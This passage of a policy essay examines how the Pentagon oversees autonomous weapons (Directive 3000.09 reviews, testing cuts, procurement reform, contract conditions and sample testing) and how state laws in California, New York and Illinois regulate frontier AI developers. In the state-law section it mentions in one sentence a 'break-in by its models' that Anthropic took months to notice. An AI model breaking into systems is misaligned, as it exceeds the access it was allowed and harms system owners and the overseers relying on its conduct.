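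Both kinds of system have to go through realistic developmental and operational tests, including a search for unexpected behavior. This applies under any type of contract, so a startup with an other transaction agreement is not exempt. Testers also have to check that software updates have not weakened critical safety features.

Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. At the first review, they check that the design limits failures, takes account of risks to bystanders and comes with a test plan. At the second, they check the testing, operator training and legal review, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves unexpectedly.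 The test director has no vote, but the director's office has a representative on the working group that advises the reviewers.

The directive sets no pass mark for testing. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, and the risk of attacking the wrong target must fall to a level that officials decide is acceptable. That is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from small drones to warships, but it lets an official in a hurry accept 20 test flights where another would want 2,000.

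Many weapons avoid the senior review because they count as semi-autonomous. The small attack drone described earlier, which needs a soldier's approval before diving on a vehicle, would be one. A drone that could attack by itself might also qualify if the military intends to use it only with an operator's approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives Anduril's Altius as a possible example. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack, though the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. The software that finds targets could have the same faults in a semi-autonomous weapon as in an autonomous one, and a tired operator may approve any target it identifies.

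Defensive systems that an operator supervises are also exempt from the senior review if they protect a base or a crewed vehicle from sudden or massed attacks by other weapons. A new system similar to Patriot, which shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, would probably qualify. In an urgent case, the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for any weapon. Because the directive does not count exercises and experiments as fielding, soldiers can also be near an armed prototype that has not had its final review.

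Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply these rules. In 2023, Breaking Defense found signs that no weapon had yet gone through the senior review, which had existed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

The directive also relies on an understaffed office. Reviewers have to check that weapons using AI comply with the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. GAO found that the division in charge of that plan had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Two months later, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete.

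### The overdue revision and the Senate's alternative

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed on September 3, and there was no public sign of a new version by early December.

The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, standard test methods and a test range for military AI, but also for removing barriers to rapid deployment. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That should stop a company from quietly replacing software that testers have approved. It could also delay a company that finds a dangerous fault and wants to switch the software off, so such contracts need an emergency procedure that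 takes hours rather than weeks.

The update could also settle whether the senior review covers software that chooses targets for other weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise a startup could sell a targeting program that affects hundreds of weapons and face less scrutiny than the maker of one autonomous drone.

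The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time, which is a reason to put the main requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June to do so in its version of the 2027 defense bill. The bill would make the senior review a legal requirement, set criteria for testing and require ways for operators to intervene. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The watchdog group POGO has since described the bill as almost done.

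### A smaller testing office and faster buying

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46, along with much of its contractor support. Hegseth cited an internal review that had found redundant work and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that the remaining staff might be too small to provide adequate oversight.

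Some of the work may well have overlapped with what the military services' own testers do, but those testers answer to the leaders of the service that wants the weapon. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would make further cuts to the director's office, reducing its funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's bill would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions.

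Hegseth overhauled weapons buying in November 2025. New portfolio executives each run a group of related programs and can give up some performance to save time. They are supposed to look for commercial products first, keep two suppliers into early production where possible and reward companies for early delivery. Hegseth argued that an 85 percent solution now is better than a perfect one stuck in testing, and that taking more risk in buying reduces the risk to troops in battle.

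There is a good case for accepting 85 percent of planned performance to get weapons sooner, because major programs are slow and troops meanwhile fight with whatever they have. Keeping two suppliers should also make it easier to ground a faulty aircraft, as the Air Force's drone wingmen showed. The weakness is that the official under pressure to deliver quickly also decides how much performance to give up. Whether a shortfall is acceptable also depends on the function, since a drone with 85 percent of its planned range is still useful, while one that obeys an abort command only 85 percent of the time is dangerous.

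The Pentagon has since put fewer officials in charge of drones. In mid-2026, Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leaders, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). In November, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described another memo, which aims to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones.

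Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to be operating by October 2027. Its planners were due to discuss buying powers for it with Congress by the end of December, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the planners' memo. A command that both buys and uses drones would suffer from their faults, so it would have a stronger reason to test them than a distant purchasing office. But its commander will also be under pressure to show quick results.

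### Conditions in a contract

The most useful requirement is an independent test before a large order. Germany did something like this after Stark's early misses. It tested Stark's and Helsing's attack drones again, and ordered from both companies in January 2026 after better results. When Britain ordered more Altius drones for Ukraine, it cited the Ukrainian navy's satisfaction with them, which is evidence from combat but not an independent test.

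Buyers can afford thorough testing on a large order. Germany reportedly plans to buy up to 12,000 attack drones for €900 million, or about €75,000 each. Destroying 300 of them in test flights would cost €22.5 million, or 2.5 percent of the total. If none failed, Germany could rule out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Thirty flights would cost a tenth as much, but even if none failed, Germany could rule out only a failure rate above about 10 percent.

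A good test result applies only to drones built the same way, so the buyer should keep testing after production starts. Armies already do this with ammunition by firing a sample from each batch. Suppose an army tests 20 drones from every batch and accepts the batch if no more than one fails. A batch with 2 percent faulty drones has a 94 percent chance of passing, while a batch with 20 percent has a 7 percent chance.

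The buyer also needs the right to stop deliveries or hold back money. The Pentagon did both with the F-35. When it began accepting jets again in 2024 with unfinished software, it withheld about $5 million for each one. Lockheed could survive that, but a startup with one product might not. A buyer that depends on the startup may pay for faulty drones to keep it in business. A second supplier makes the threat to stop deliveries or payment more credible, and so does a contract that releases part of the withheld money for repairs.

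Warranties have a poor record in American weapons contracts. Congress began requiring them for most major weapons in the 1980s, and GAO found in 1996 that the government was getting back about 5 cents for every dollar it spent on them. Congress repealed the requirement the next year. The warranties may still have been useful if they led contractors to build better weapons to avoid claims. But a startup's warranty is worth no more than the company's assets, and an attack drone that misses usually destroys the evidence of what went wrong.

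Paying for reliability could work better. Suppose a startup sells 1,000 drones for $75 million, and 10 percent of them fail. A $3 million repair would cut that to 2 percent. At a fixed price, the startup gains nothing from the repair unless it helps win later orders. If the contract cuts the price by 1 percent for each percentage point of failures, the repair saves the startup $6 million. The army should measure failures in its own sample tests, because in combat the army and the startup could not agree on whether a fault or Russian jamming brought a drone down.

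Buyers could also share their failure data. British, German and Ukrainian forces have all flown Helsing's HX-2, reportedly with very different results, and a common record of flights, conditions and faults would help explain why. The Senate's proposed repository could do this for the American services if it also recorded how much each weapon flew. But a company that loses money for every reported failure has a reason to hide near misses, so the buyer should keep those reports separate from payment. One model is NASA's confidential safety reporting system for pilots, who get some protection from penalties in return for admitting mistakes.

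### Test ranges and private testers

A test range for attack drones needs empty land, closed airspace and permission to jam radio and satellite signals, which can disrupt airliners and phone networks nearby. Few places offer all of these, and startups compete with the military's largest programs for time there. If a startup has enough cash for 15 months and waits four months for a range, it has used more than a quarter of that time before its first test.

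Rich startups can build their own test sites. Anduril tests at six sites, which gives it an advantage over smaller competitors but leaves outsiders dependent on what it chooses to report. Other companies can rent space at places like the airport in Pendleton, Oregon, which leases land and airspace to drone companies. The test range in the president's June memorandum would help with testing AI, but it depends on Congress funding it.

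Private companies also sell testing, and some have a conflict of interest. In 2024, the Pentagon hired Scale AI, a venture-backed company, to develop methods for testing large language models. A year later, it hired Scale AI to build a military planning system that uses AI agents. A buyer should not have to rely on Scale AI to test its rivals' products fairly, though it may do so. Testers who depend on fees from drone makers have a milder conflict, since a harsh report could drive away future customers. The buyer can avoid both problems by choosing and paying a tester that sells no weapons or AI of its own.

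### The cost of heavy conditions

Strict conditions may favor established contractors. The 300 test flights would cost 2.5 percent of a €900 million order but 45 percent of a €50 million one. A contractor with its own test pilots, lawyers and cleared staff can also handle the paperwork more easily. When the FDA moved certain medical devices to a less demanding class, inexperienced companies submitted far more of them, which suggests that the stricter rules had held those companies back.

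If the conditions drive startups away, the military loses their products and the pressure they put on established contractors to improve. It may also become less safe, because a buyer with only one supplier cannot easily refuse a faulty weapon. According to DefenseScoop's (2025) account of GAO's audit, the Defense Innovation Unit had not set measures for assessing its own work, which is one reason officials might misjudge this trade-off.

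The government can require the same evidence from every company while paying for more of it. If it provides the range and buys the drones destroyed in testing, a startup no longer needs its investors to fund those trials. The number of test flights required could also depend on the size of the order and the danger to bystanders. An army might accept 30 flights for a trial batch of 100 scouting drones that soldiers will fly over empty land, but want 300 before it buys thousands of armed ones. Delay is harder to compensate for, so a buyer that requires a test should also promise a date for it.

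### State laws for AI developers

State AI laws work mainly through disclosure, because no state buys enough AI to impose conditions as an army can. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and protect employees who report dangers. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

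New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither reporting deadline helps until someone notices the incident, and Anthropic took months to notice one break-in by its models.

Both laws leave the release decision with the developer. An earlier version of New York's bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators dropped that ban before the law took effect. The fines are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. Bad publicity and shareholder lawsuits probably deter a listed company more than the fines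 do.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes furthest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Evaluators such as METR currently need a developer's permission, so a legal duty to admit auditors is a considerable advance. How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors can see and who picks them. An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test in its own safety plan, but if those tests are too easy, a company with a dangerous model can still pass.

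The revenue threshold spares small companies a heavy burden, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models might be. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a venture-funded AI developer, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product to sell. Such a company can afford to train a powerful model while avoiding the strictest duties, and it may be under more pressure to impress investors than a rival that already has customers. Lawmakers could close this gap by counting the money a developer has raised, or its spending on computing, along with its revenue.
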